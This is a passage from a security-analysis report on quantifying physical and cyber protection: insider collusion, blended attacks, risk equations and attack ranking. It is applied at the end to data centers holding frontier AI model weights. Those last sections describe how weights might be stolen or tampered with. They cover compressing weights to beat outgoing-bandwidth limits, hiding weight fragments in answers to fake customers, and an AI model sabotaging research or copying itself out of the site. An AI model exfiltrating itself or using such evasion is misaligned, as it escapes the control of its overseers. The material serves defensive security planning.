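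A second person is not a fully independent safeguard. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists his three reasons: one error can defeat several safeguards, people leave work to each other, and extra protection encourages them to take more risks. The paper's simulation supported two of these. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show the need to think carefully about how many guards are needed, not that more guards would bring no benefit. It seems that a second technician is likewise useful but shouldn't be the only safeguard.

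### When both people are in on it

Suppose data hall staff may handle drives only in pairs. If one steals a drive, an honest partner notices with probability 0.9 and then reports it with probability 0.8, so the partner's P_D is 0.72. Guards at the exit find a hidden drive half the time. The owner is considering having a third employee count the drives before the pair leaves, which would reveal a missing drive 80 percent of the time.

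| Safeguards | P_D with one thief and an honest partner | P_D with two thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.72 | 0 |
| Partner and exit search | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Partner, exit search and count | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The count looks like a minor improvement against a single thief, but it reduces two thieves' chance of success from 50 to 10 percent, because they would need to recruit a third person.

Rotating work partners protects less than it seems to against two insiders working together, because they can wait until they are paired. If two of 20 technicians are thieves and a computer pairs everyone at random each shift, the two have a 5 percent chance of working together on a given shift, but a 93 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 shifts.

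Attackers may also force partners to cooperate. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. No vetting would have prevented this, because the robbers, Bunn and Sagan report, forced two managers to help by kidnapping their families.

A site's design basis threat determines whether it has to plan for colluding insiders. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan describe, most nuclear security experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan put the share of insider-only conspiracies in the 1990 study at about 10 percent, but the study's own count is 12 out of 62, or 19 percent.

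Analyzing every combination of insiders who might collude is impractical, since a site with 200 employees has 19,900 possible pairs. The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that make collusion difficult, such as compartments and surveillance.

### Is P_D for a trusted person just a guess?

Testers can estimate a fence sensor's P_D by climbing the fence 29 times and counting the alarms, but they can't make honest technicians steal to see how often colleagues report them. Much of an insider's P_D depends on friendship, boredom and people's willingness to accuse each other, so critics can fairly call it close to guesswork. The IAEA itself says that preventive measures are difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

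The available evidence suggests that expert guesses may be too high. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had earlier worked at five US nuclear plants. He voiced militant views to colleagues there, and apparently none of his fellow union members reported him, although the rules required it. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 percent had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand, but their organizations ignored the signs. (This figure benefits from hindsight, because it leaves out all the employees who worried someone and then did nothing.)

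Sites can at least test part of P_D. With management's permission, an employee can try to carry a dummy drive past the exit search or enter a false record to see whether anyone queries it. Such tests can quickly correct misplaced confidence. A manufacturer was sure that its radiation monitor would detect a particular sample, but a security expert carried it through undetected three times out of five. If the true P_D had been 0.95, the chance of that many misses would have been only about 0.1 percent.

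Tests still can't show whether a technician would report a friend. It is probably better to set that probability to zero and recalculate P_D. At the data hall, P_D without the partner is 0.50 with only the exit search and 0.90 with both the search and the count. An owner who finds 0.90 acceptable doesn't need to know whether the partner would report a friend, but a site that relies on the exit search alone depends heavily on that one person's honesty. The method is useful for finding weak points, but an insider P_E of 0.83 shouldn't be used to decide whether a site meets a requirement of 0.80.

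### When the alarm system is under attack

Outsiders can gain some of an insider's advantages by breaking into the site's computers. In a blended attack, they combine a computer intrusion with a physical one. The computer intrusion may come months before the physical attack, or after it. The IAEA recommends evaluating the protection system's network separately, then analyzing scenarios in which attackers have already compromised it. In some of these, operators in the alarm station unknowingly receive falsified alarm data or camera pictures.

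Suppose every alarm at the data hall reaches the operator over one network link. If the link fails, P_C in the EASI formula is zero, and so is P_I on both the front and dock paths, however good the sensors are.

A link failure is most dangerous when the operator's screen still shows that all is well, because the supervisor doesn't know to post guards at the doors and the site's official P_I remains 0.50. Regular test signals can reveal an ordinary fault, but an attacker who can falsify alarms may be able to falsify the test signals too. It therefore helps if someone occasionally opens a door and phones the operator to ask what the screen shows. The owner could also give the hall door's sensor a separate link, so that if the main link failed, P_I would fall to 0.35 on both paths instead of to zero.

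### Adding computer steps to a path

Gordon and Wyss at Sandia tried two ways of adding a computer intrusion to EASI in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (2005). Their invented facility had a fence, a portal, a vault and two networks that controlled different parts of the protection. The attackers could hack either network, both or neither before breaking in. Gordon and Wyss assumed that a successful hack completely defeats whatever the network controls, that attackers know whether it worked, and that responders who arrive in time always win.

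The bounding method first removes the hacked elements and calculates how well the remaining physical protection works (P_EP). It then combines this with the chance that the network's defenses stop the hack (P_EC):

P_E = 1 − (1 − P_EP) × (1 − P_EC)

The expected value method leaves the elements in place but multiplies their detection probabilities and delays by P_EC before running EASI.

At the data hall, suppose one network controls the sensors at the building door and in the corridor, but not the locks, and has a 0.5 chance of stopping a hack. Without those two sensors, EASI gives 0.58 for the front path. The methods then give:

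| Attack on the front path | P_E, assuming responders always win |
|---|---|
| Break-in only | 0.69 |
| Hack and break-in, bounding method | 0.79 |
| Hack and break-in, expected value method | 0.64 |

Under the bounding method, thieves would do better not to hack unless P_EC fell below about 0.28. Gordon and Wyss found the same pattern at their facility and concluded that physical and network protection have to be balanced, since attackers will ignore a strong network if the doors are weak. They preferred the bounding method because it shows how much the loss of each element matters and when attackers would switch from one kind of attack to the other.

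But the formula treats a failed hack as the end of the attack. Thieves can still climb the fence if their hack fails unnoticed. Those who try the hack first face the weakened system half the time and the full system the other half, so P_E averages 0.64, lower than for a break-in alone. As long as a failed hack goes unnoticed, trying one first is always worthwhile, however good the network's defenses are. The expected value method also gives 0.64, though it treats the two sensors as failing independently even though a hack would disable both. An analyst could use the bounding method to find the most important elements, then calculate separately what happens if the thieves carry on after a failed hack.

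### PACRAT

Both Sandia methods represent the hack as a single probability. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, describes a prototype from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that models the hack step by step. The prototype, called the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT), puts rooms and computer systems on the same map. The user enters the physical and network areas, the connections between them, the target, and the safeguards on each connection. Each safeguard has a detection probability and a delay, with separate values for fast and stealthy attacks.

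The user also specifies what an attacker can do in each area, and these actions may change conditions in other areas. For example, someone who reaches the access control server might be able to open every lock it controls.

PACRAT then simulates many attacks by a lone attacker, who moves stealthily until detected and as fast as possible afterward. The first detection starts the response clock, and the attacker wins by finishing before time runs out. The user doesn't choose the route, so the simulation can find routes that the site's planners overlooked. To represent an insider, the analyst starts the attacker farther inside.

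The researchers first modeled an electrical substation where the attacker had to open a switch, either by hand or by computer. A later model covered the theft of an object, so the attacker also had to get out. One system they evaluated was much more secure than its operators had assumed, because its alarms and access controls were separate, so hacking the locks would not have silenced the alarms.

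PACRAT's routes are easier to trust than its success rates. The researchers say little data exists on how well computer safeguards detect or delay an attacker, and the paper's sample values are only illustrative. For example, it gives two-factor authentication, a firewall and a network access control program the same detection probability (0.25) and the same delays, and its fast attack takes twice as long as its stealthy one. The researchers planned tests to obtain better values, but those values may not stay accurate for long. A steel door tested last year will probably delay an intruder about as long today, while a firewall's delay can drop to almost nothing when someone discovers a flaw in its software.

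## Turning the results into decisions about risk and spending

A P_E of 0.39 on the dock path tells the owner of the data hall that thieves would probably succeed there, but not how much to spend on stopping them. That also depends on how likely an attack is and how much a successful one would cost. Sandia's usual equation combines all three:

Risk = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the probability of an attack in a given period, and C is the consequence of a successful one. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that thieves attack the hall in the next ten years, and losing the drives would cost $10 million. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.61 × $10 million, or $610,000. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, note that risk has the same units as C, so if C is measured in deaths, risk is too.

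The 10 percent is the weakest number in this calculation. Biringer and Danneels rate P_A instead of calculating it. They ask in turn whether an adversary is present, has the resources for the attack, has a history or intention of attacking, and is targeting the facility. The rating starts at "very low" and rises with each "yes". They use the ratings mainly to rank threats.

Many analysts avoid the problem by setting P_A to 1 and reporting conditional risk, which is the expected loss if an attack occurs. For the data hall, this is $6.1 million. The convention stops an owner from making a weak site look safe by assuming nobody will attack it. In the early 1990s, some people wanted the US Department of Energy to use a lower value because attacks on its sites seemed unlikely and budgets were tight. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a 1993 conference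 paper, argued that attacks were unlikely because the sites were well protected. If so, cutting protection because P_A is low could raise P_A.

### Comparing two upgrades

Suppose the owner can afford only one of two upgrades. A stronger dock door with a better sensor costs $300,000. Thieves would need 150 seconds to force it instead of 30, and its P_D would be 0.9 instead of 0.4. EASI then gives a P_I of 0.85 for the dock path, and with three responders P_E rises from 0.39 to 0.66. The other upgrade, the extra minute of delay at the storage, costs $200,000 and raises P_E from 0.39 to 0.53 on the dock path and from 0.54 to 0.64 on the front path. Both prices include ten years of maintenance and testing, which the IAEA wants designers to consider.

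The table shows how much each upgrade reduces conditional risk.

| What the thieves do after the upgrade | Dock door: reduction | Dock door: reduction per dollar | Storage delay: reduction | Storage delay: reduction per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the dock | $2.7 million | $9 | $1.4 million | $7 |
| Use the weaker path into the hall | $1.5 million | $5 | $1.4 million | $7 |
| Choose the weakest path to the hall or a backup room | $0.6 million | $2 | $0.6 million | $3 |

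If the thieves keep using the dock, the door is the better buy. But the new door makes the dock harder to get through than the front, where P_E is still 0.54, so thieves who study the site will climb the fence instead. Part of the money spent on the door is then wasted, and the storage delay is better value.

The last row adds a backup room in another building, where a theft would also cost $10 million and P_E is 0.45. Once either upgrade is in place, the backup room is the easiest target, so both upgrades lose most of their value. The owner should probably look at the backup room before buying either.

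*Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar change of ranking in simulations of four attacks on a hypothetical reactor. Without portable backup equipment, the most dangerous attack had a 0.33 probability of damaging the core. Giving operators the equipment reduced this to 0.04. The probability for another attack fell only from 0.18 to 0.13, which made it the most dangerous of the four. A plant that kept spending according to the original ranking would be prioritizing an attack that was no longer the most dangerous.

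### Why critics reject attack probabilities

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures of similar pumps, and installing a spare doesn't change that rate. Attackers, however, may go elsewhere when the owner adds a guard. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1970s study that established probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for reactor accidents, considered using the method for security and rejected it in 1976. He concluded that estimates of attack probability could not meet important statistical requirements, according to *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* by Durán, Wyss and colleagues.

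*Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security* (Wyss, 2022) lists what an estimate of P_A would have to cover. Some group, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, has to want the outcome, find a weakness, and obtain the tools and skills. It also has to accept the costs and the chance of failure, and prefer this attack to every other opportunity it knows of, at any site. Several of these conditions depend on P_E and C, so the three terms of the risk equation aren't independent. An analyst who changes P_E but holds P_A fixed misses deterrence and the possibility that attackers may switch targets.

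This could badly mislead a company with two data halls. Suppose both halls have a P_E of 0.39 and a C of $10 million, and the first has a 10 percent chance of being attacked. The company adds the storage delay there, and half of the would-be attackers go to the second hall instead.

| | Risk from these attackers at the first hall | Risk from these attackers at the second hall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
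| Before the upgrade | $610,000 | 0 | $610,000 |
| After the upgrade, if nobody switches | $470,000 | 0 | $470,000 |
| After the upgrade, if half switch | $235,000 | $305,000 | $540,000 |

The manager of the first hall can report a 61 percent fall in risk, but the company's overall risk has fallen by only 11 percent. The company would have been better off if the upgrade had deterred nobody, because the attackers would then have faced the stronger hall instead of moving to a weaker one.

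P_A can also change for reasons unrelated to the site, such as a war or a new tool. *Logical Foundations for Protecting Materials and Facilities from those with Malicious Intent* (Caskey, Williams and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a calculated risk as valid only for one moment and one set of perspectives. Attackers may even adapt during the attack. In 2008, the gunmen in the Taj Mahal Palace hotel in Mumbai followed live news coverage and changed their tactics.

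### What the National Research Council advised

Congress directed the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons complex to seek outside advice on whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and similar methods could improve its security. The resulting US National Research Council report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011), "advises against the use of" PRA "in designing security" for the complex "at this time". The same recommendation supports using some of the tools associated with PRA to understand the full range of risks.

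The committee's main reason was that no comprehensive analytical basis exists for defining the strategies an adversary might use or their probabilities of success. This affects P_E as well as P_A, because P_E is a probability of defeating particular attacks. Setting P_A to 1 therefore doesn't fully answer the committee's objection.

The committee still considered structured assessments useful for finding vulnerabilities and allocating limited resources, provided people use the techniques appropriately. It wanted sites to study how their security measures depend on one another, consider a wider range of adversary aims and tactics, and keep track of what an adversary could learn about them. It also held that no risk method can determine how much the security program should cost, because the government has to decide how much risk to accept.

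### What relative comparisons can still show

Defenders of the risk equation can concede that P_A is very uncertain and still use the equation to compare upgrades. If the same thieves threaten the hall whichever upgrade the owner chooses, P_A multiplies both benefits equally and can't change their order. For the same spending, the storage delay yields $7 of benefit for every $5 from the dock door, whether P_A is 1 percent or 50 percent, as long as thieves look for the weaker path into the hall.

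The owner can also calculate how likely an attack would have to be to justify the cost. The storage delay costs $200,000 and saves an average of $1.4 million per attack, so it pays for itself if the chance of an attack over ten years is at least about 14 percent. An owner who thinks the chance is between 20 and 40 percent doesn't need a better estimate, but a range of 1 to 30 percent gives no clear answer. For rare attacks with extreme consequences, the range may be much wider.

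The argument from relative comparisons also fails when the options address different adversaries. Having a third employee count the drives raises the chance of catching a lone dishonest technician from 0.86 to 0.97. If being caught stops the technician, this saves an average of $1.1 million per attempted theft. At a cost of $100,000, that is $11 saved per dollar spent, compared with $7 for the storage delay. But the $11 is per attempted inside theft and the $7 is per attempted break-in, so the storage delay is the better buy if a break-in is more than about 1.6 times as likely as an inside theft. The owner therefore has to estimate at least the ratio of the two probabilities.

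Some analysts try to include the attacker's choice in the estimate. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) describes a method that lets the likelihood of each attack change as defenses change, then compares costs and benefits. This method could correct the company's mistake about its two halls, but the analyst has to estimate what attackers want and how much they know.

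Wyss accepts that broad comparisons of very different risks may be useful, and that recent intelligence can justify moving guards to a threatened site at short notice. He objects mainly to using P_A to compare similar risks in detail or to choose investments that have to last for years.

Relative comparisons can also justify cuts. Yadav and colleagues found that their hypothetical plant could remove four guard posts and still keep the attackers' chance of success below its original level. Removing a fifth post would push it above that level. Such cuts matter to plant owners because security forces make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several US plants. An error that affects both calculations equally may cancel out, which makes the comparison more reliable than either number. But the comparison covers only the simulated attacks. In a different attack, the plant would have four fewer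 posts, and the backup equipment might not help.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

Sandia's alternative, Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES), uses the difficulty of an attack instead of its likelihood. Analysts start with a scenario that would give the adversary a good chance of success, then ask what the adversary would need to carry it out. They score six factors for preparation, such as the number of people, their training and the rarity of their tools, and six for execution, such as stealth, ingenuity and the coordination of separate teams. Scores run from 0, for something most people could manage, to 4, for something that typically requires elite forces or state support.

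The difficulty of each phase is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The analyst then plots every scenario by difficulty and consequence. Attacks that are both easy and harmful come first, and defending against a harder, less harmful one may achieve nothing while they remain possible. Durán and colleagues also tell analysts to check the "next easiest" attack after every improvement. At the data hall, this check would have revealed the front path.

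Difficulty has an advantage over P_A because it depends on the target, so it doesn't change whenever a new group appears or an old one loses interest. It may also be a better guide to spending than P_E, which Wyss, Clem and colleagues (2010) criticize as strongly nonlinear in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*. In the simple engagement model, for example, a second responder raises P_N against three intruders from 0.04 to 0.225, and a third raises it to 0.50. The third seems worth more than the second for the same salary, but only because the second is already there.

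Both the scores and the way of combining them still involve judgment. Suppose one attack scores 3 because it requires a rare tool, and scores 0 on everything else. Another scores 1 on all six preparation factors. The formula gives 3.0 for the first attack and √6, or about 2.4, for the second, so the second is rated easier. Adding the scores instead would give 3 and 6 and reverse the order. Durán and colleagues mention that analysts have combined scores in other ways, and a ranking that changes with the formula is a weak basis for deciding how to spend money.

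The method also fits some insiders badly. It treats a trusted employee's help as something the adversary has to acquire, and gives a higher score if the employee has more sensitive access. This makes sense for outsiders who need to recruit someone, but a technician who has that access and decides to steal already meets the requirement.

Durán and colleagues applied RIMES to 14 attack scenarios for a generic small reactor. Most of the attacks that would melt the core were very difficult. One was only moderately difficult, but a simple change to the reactor building would fix that, which is useful to know before construction. RIMES can't determine when the owner can stop adding protection. Someone still has to decide whether the easiest attack is hard enough to deter the adversaries of concern, which requires a view of who they are.

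### Games in which the defender moves first

Game theorists model the attacker's choice directly. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it and picks the best response. Suppose one patrol has to protect the data hall, where a theft would cost $10 million, and a repair workshop, where it would cost $4 million. The patrol stops any attack where it is posted, and an attack on the other building always succeeds.

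If the patrol always guards the hall, attackers choose the workshop and the owner loses $4 million. If it guards each building on half the nights, chosen at random, attackers choose the hall and the average loss is $5 million. The best plan is to guard the hall on a random 71 percent of nights and the workshop on the rest. The average loss is then $2.9 million whichever building they attack, so the owner doesn't need to predict their choice.

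The plan works only if attackers know the percentages but not where the patrol is tonight. If an insider tells them where it is, they can always attack the unguarded building, and the average loss doubles to $5.7 million. The owner also has to list every target. If the list omits a third building where a theft would cost $6 million, the patrol will never visit it and attackers will go there.

Wyss considers game theory poorly suited to problems with many adversaries and many possible targets, especially when attacks are rare and their consequences extreme. That seems right for deciding how much a company should spend on security over 20 years. The objection is weaker for a patrol schedule, where there are few choices and the owner can change the plan next week.

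### Worst cases and possibilities

Another approach that doesn't require P_A is to find the most damage an attacker with given resources could do, and then reduce it. Path analysis already does this on a small scale when it rates the whole site by its most vulnerable path.

The result depends heavily on the resources the analyst assumes the attacker has. At the invented cooling plant, an attacker who can reach only one room has to choose the power room, so protecting that room is enough. An attacker who can reach two rooms could wreck both pumps instead. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) reports that in many systems, slightly changing the assumed number of attacked components produces a completely different list of critical ones.

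They also show how much the choice of measure matters. Their example is a small power grid with three possible blackouts, only one of which the owner can prevent. The most likely (probability 0.10) would cause a loss of 15 megawatt-hours, the next (0.05) a loss of 20, and the least likely (0.001) a loss of 1,000.

| Blackout prevented | Average loss (MWh) | Chance of losing at least 20 MWh | Worst loss (MWh) |
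|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| 15 MWh | 2.0 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| 20 MWh | 2.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 MWh | 2.5 | 0.050 | 20 |

Each measure favors a different choice, and all of them are reasonable. An owner who could survive many small blackouts but not a large one should look at the last column. An analyst who reports only the average is deciding for the owner which measure to use.

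Eisenberg and Alderson argue that analysts should use possibility theory instead of probability to assess attacks. The most plausible outcome gets a possibility of 1, and the possibility that at least one of several things happens is the highest of their individual possibilities, not the sum. In the grid example, they divide each probability by that of normal operation, 0.849, so the rare blackout's possibility is about 0.0012. If the analyst ignores everything at or below 0.001, the rare blackout disappears from the probability-based average loss but remains in the possibility-based worst case.

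This example shows how a cut-off can determine the result unnoticed, but it isn't a strong argument for using possibilities, because the two scores differ only through the division by 0.849. Possibilities would be more useful if experts judged them separately from probabilities, as Eisenberg and Alderson do in a later example. It is probably easier to say whether the official adversary could carry out an attack than how often anyone would try. Someone still has to choose the cut-off, much as officials decide what to include in a design basis threat.

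### Attacks that nobody put in the model

Vulnerability assessors, who look for ways to defeat security systems, object that formal models lead owners to favor what can be counted. Roger Johnston, who led teams of assessors at Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories, is one of the best-known critics. An owner can calculate the benefit of a new sensor from its P_D but has no comparable number for a guard who is good at noticing odd behavior, so the owner is more likely to spend the money on the sensor. A model also can't include an attack that nobody has thought of.

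The National Research Council's committee shared part of this concern. It found that the attack scenarios used to design and test security at the weapons sites were inadequate, and recommended supplementing the sites' vulnerability assessments with creative ways of generating new scenarios. Durán and colleagues advise bringing in independent analysts, because designers are often poor at imagining how someone might misuse their own system.

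Safety engineers have a similar problem with accidents. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2022) argues that nobody can assign a probability to a failure mode before discovering it. When a Texas reactor shut down unexpectedly in 1995, three of its 57 control rods stopped just short of full insertion because of an unforeseen problem with a new fuel design. The reactor stayed safe because its designers had allowed a margin for error. Attackers make such surprises more likely because they have a reason to look for what the designers missed.

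The assessors' criticism is a good reason to pay people to look for inventive ways to defeat a design before paying for upgrades. At the data hall, noticing the backup room on a walk around the site would have changed the estimated value of both upgrades more than any refinement of EASI. But an inventive assessor can probably find some way into any site, and an owner who receives 30 such findings can use scores and calculations, even rough ones, to decide which to fix first.

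An owner can also reduce the harm from unforeseen attacks by reducing C. Durán and colleagues note that security specialists tend to concentrate on making attacks harder, although limiting the damage often helps against more attacks. If the data hall's owner encrypts the drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, a theft might cost $2 million instead of $10 million. Conditional risk on the dock path would then fall from $6.1 million to $1.2 million. Risk on a path missing from the diagram would fall by the same proportion, provided the thieves couldn't also get the keys.

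## Applying the method to a data center that holds frontier models

The owner of a data hall that holds the weights of a frontier AI model can follow the same steps as in the earlier examples, from identifying the targets to calculating P_E. But weights are information and don't behave like drums of uranium, so not all of the method carries over. Few published sources apply physical protection methods to such a site, so an analyst has to infer much of what does.

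### What an attacker might want

The weights are in at least two places: in storage and, while the model runs, in the chips' working memory. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during computation, which makes the chips attractive targets. This is the first draft of a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Besides weights, the draft covers research, software, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison) and the models' outputs (which could help someone imitate them).

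The table lists what a thief, a saboteur or someone tampering in secret might do with each target.

| Target | Theft | Sabotage | Covert tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Copy the file or take the drive | Destroy every copy | Alter the file |
| Weights in working memory | Copy them while the model runs | Interrupt the model | Change how the model behaves |
| Encryption keys | Unlock stolen files | Erase them, so the owner can't read the weights | Substitute a key the attacker knows |
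| Research secrets | Read, photograph or overhear them | Delete the records | Plant false results |
| Chips | Carry them away | Wreck them | Add a hidden component |
| Power and cooling | Little worth taking | Shut down the site | Make equipment fail later |

The fault trees used to find a nuclear plant's vital areas also work for power and cooling, and even for theft. Write M for copying the weights from working memory, S for taking the encrypted storage and K for getting its keys:

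Theft of usable weights = M + (S × K)

This has the same form as the tree for the cooling plant, so the owner has to protect the working memory and either the storage or the keys.

The tree is incomplete if there are copies of the weights outside the data hall. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, warns about backups, files left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A thief who can take such a laptop from a café doesn't need to break into the data hall. Until the owner finds these copies and either deletes them or protects them as well as those in the hall, the hall's P_E is a poor measure of the chance of theft.

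Chips are the target most like nuclear material, because staff can count them and a thief has to carry them out. RAND describes a break-in at a data facility in Chicago where the attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Doors, guards and inventory checks help against that kind of theft.

Physical protection measures help much less with research secrets than with model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI progress, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough for some of them. The experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. The report's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that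 few people have all of it. A stolen technique is less immediately useful than stolen weights, since the thief needs computing power, data and skilled staff to apply it.

### Five tiers of attacker

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by the resources they can devote to one operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same tiers.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
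|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, with state resources | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

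The SL5 draft uses the fifth tier as its benchmark, a much stronger adversary than US reactor owners have to plan for.

The tiers are useful for deciding how ambitious to be, but they aren't yet a design basis threat. A designer needs to know how many people would break in, what tools they would carry and whether they would kill. A thousand people working for years might spend most of their time studying the network and recruiting a technician, then send two people to the site or nobody. A budget of $1 billion could easily pay for a break-in by two thieves or by ten. In the simple engagement model, three responders at the data hall had a P_N of 0.775 against two thieves, but it would be almost zero against ten.

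RAND built its tiers around the theft of weights, and mostly assumed that a foreign state would steal them secretly. A state that wanted to destroy the site would need different people and equipment, so the owner needs a separate description of that attack. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the measures for the third tier would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder attackers in the fifth. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant for the fifth tier, was not yet achievable.

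The SL5 draft also counts as an insider an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the site. The first version has no measures specifically for this threat, though Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defenses against states to help. A limit on the data leaving the site would affect such a model, but a badge check would not, because the model is already inside the site.

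### Separate designs for theft, sabotage and tampering

Protecting a data center against theft requires a different design from protecting it against sabotage, as it does at a nuclear site. Protecting it against tampering requires a third, because the intruder also has to keep the owner from discovering the change. The SL5 draft therefore bases its physical requirements on whether the owner is worried only about the theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and other threats.

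Tampering can be faster than theft. Suppose intruders on the data hall's front path want to hide a device near the machines. Hiding it takes 30 seconds, compared with 180 to remove the storage. The intruders finish in 240 seconds on average, while responders need 300 seconds even if the alarm is raised at the fence. EASI gives a P_I of 0.19, compared with 0.69 for the theft.

But a late alarm is still useful here, because staff can then search the hall for the device. The chance that at least one sensor on the path leads to a confirmed alarm is more than 0.999, so the owner will almost always know that someone was inside. If the search finds 80 percent of such devices before they do any harm, searching alone defeats about 80 percent of attempts. P_I doesn't include this benefit, because it measures only the chance that responders interrupt an attack.

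An insider may hide the device without setting off an alarm, so the owner also needs routine searches. RAND's security levels include regular sweeps for unauthorized devices from the third level up. Hardware can also arrive with a hidden component already inside, which perimeter security won't detect. The SL5 draft calls for owners to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward.

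Altered weights are fairly easy to find if the owner has a trustworthy record to compare them with. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, changes when anyone edits the file. A checksum doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the training data, because the owner's own training run produced the bad weights, so the checksum matches. Thiergart and colleagues call the reliable detection of poisoned data an open research problem.

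### Copies that nobody misses

An inventory check can reveal stolen uranium because less of it remains, but copying model weights leaves the original in place and working. A check will therefore find a missing drive but won't show that weights were copied. In the earlier example of an employee who stole computer parts over a year, four inventory checks had a combined 59 percent chance of revealing the loss, whereas they would have no chance of revealing copied weights.

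Late detection is also less useful for model weights than for nuclear material. Police may find a stolen drum of uranium months later and take it back. They could also seize a thief's copy of the weights, but nobody could be sure it was the only one. A site that holds weights therefore has to stop any copy from leaving.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested hidden marks in a model's weights that would help its owner prove where a stolen copy came from. They considered this defense cheap and effective. It may deter some thieves, but like camera footage of a burglary, it provides evidence only after the theft.

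Containment is unreliable too, because the weights might leave through a cable. The owner has to treat each network connection as an exit.

### A slow connection as a barrier

Suppose the weights are a 2-terabyte file, which is 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. A slow connection therefore delays a thief much as a heavy door does, but for days instead of seconds.

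The SL5 draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area where the weights are. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit to be low enough to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). None of these works treats the limit as delay in the sense used for nuclear sites. Treating it that way is this report's inference, but it allows the same arithmetic to be used.

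Delay can help even before a theft is detected, which seems to contradict the rule that only delay after detection counts. If a theft takes ten years, the weights will probably be worthless before it is complete. A delay of days or weeks also helps, because the thief has to stay hidden throughout and every day is another chance for someone to notice.

Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection per day, p. A theft that takes T days then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With an invented p of 5 percent, the 2-terabyte file gives these results:

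| Connection | How much the thief compresses the file | Time to send it | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Not at all | 4.4 hours | 0.99 |
| 10 megabits per second | Not at all | 18.5 days | 0.39 |
| 10 megabits per second | 16-fold | 1.2 days | 0.94 |
| 10 megabits per second | 100-fold | 4.4 hours | 0.99 |

Compression is the barrier's main weakness. Companies compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, but a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage afterward with extra training. Brown and colleagues report compressing a model of 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold this way, with a 1.6 percent loss in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

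The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker because it comes largely from measuring how closely the compressed weights of larger models match the originals, and a close match doesn't guarantee that the repaired model performs as well. A frontier model may also behave differently from one with 1.5 billion parameters. Still, an owner who sets the limit from the full file size assumes the thief won't compress it, which is like measuring how long a door resists hand tools when the adversary has power tools.

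A thief may not get the whole connection either. Brown and colleagues assume that the owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to fake customers. The time needed is then:

T = compressed file size / (data per customer per day × number of fake customers × share that can hide stolen data)

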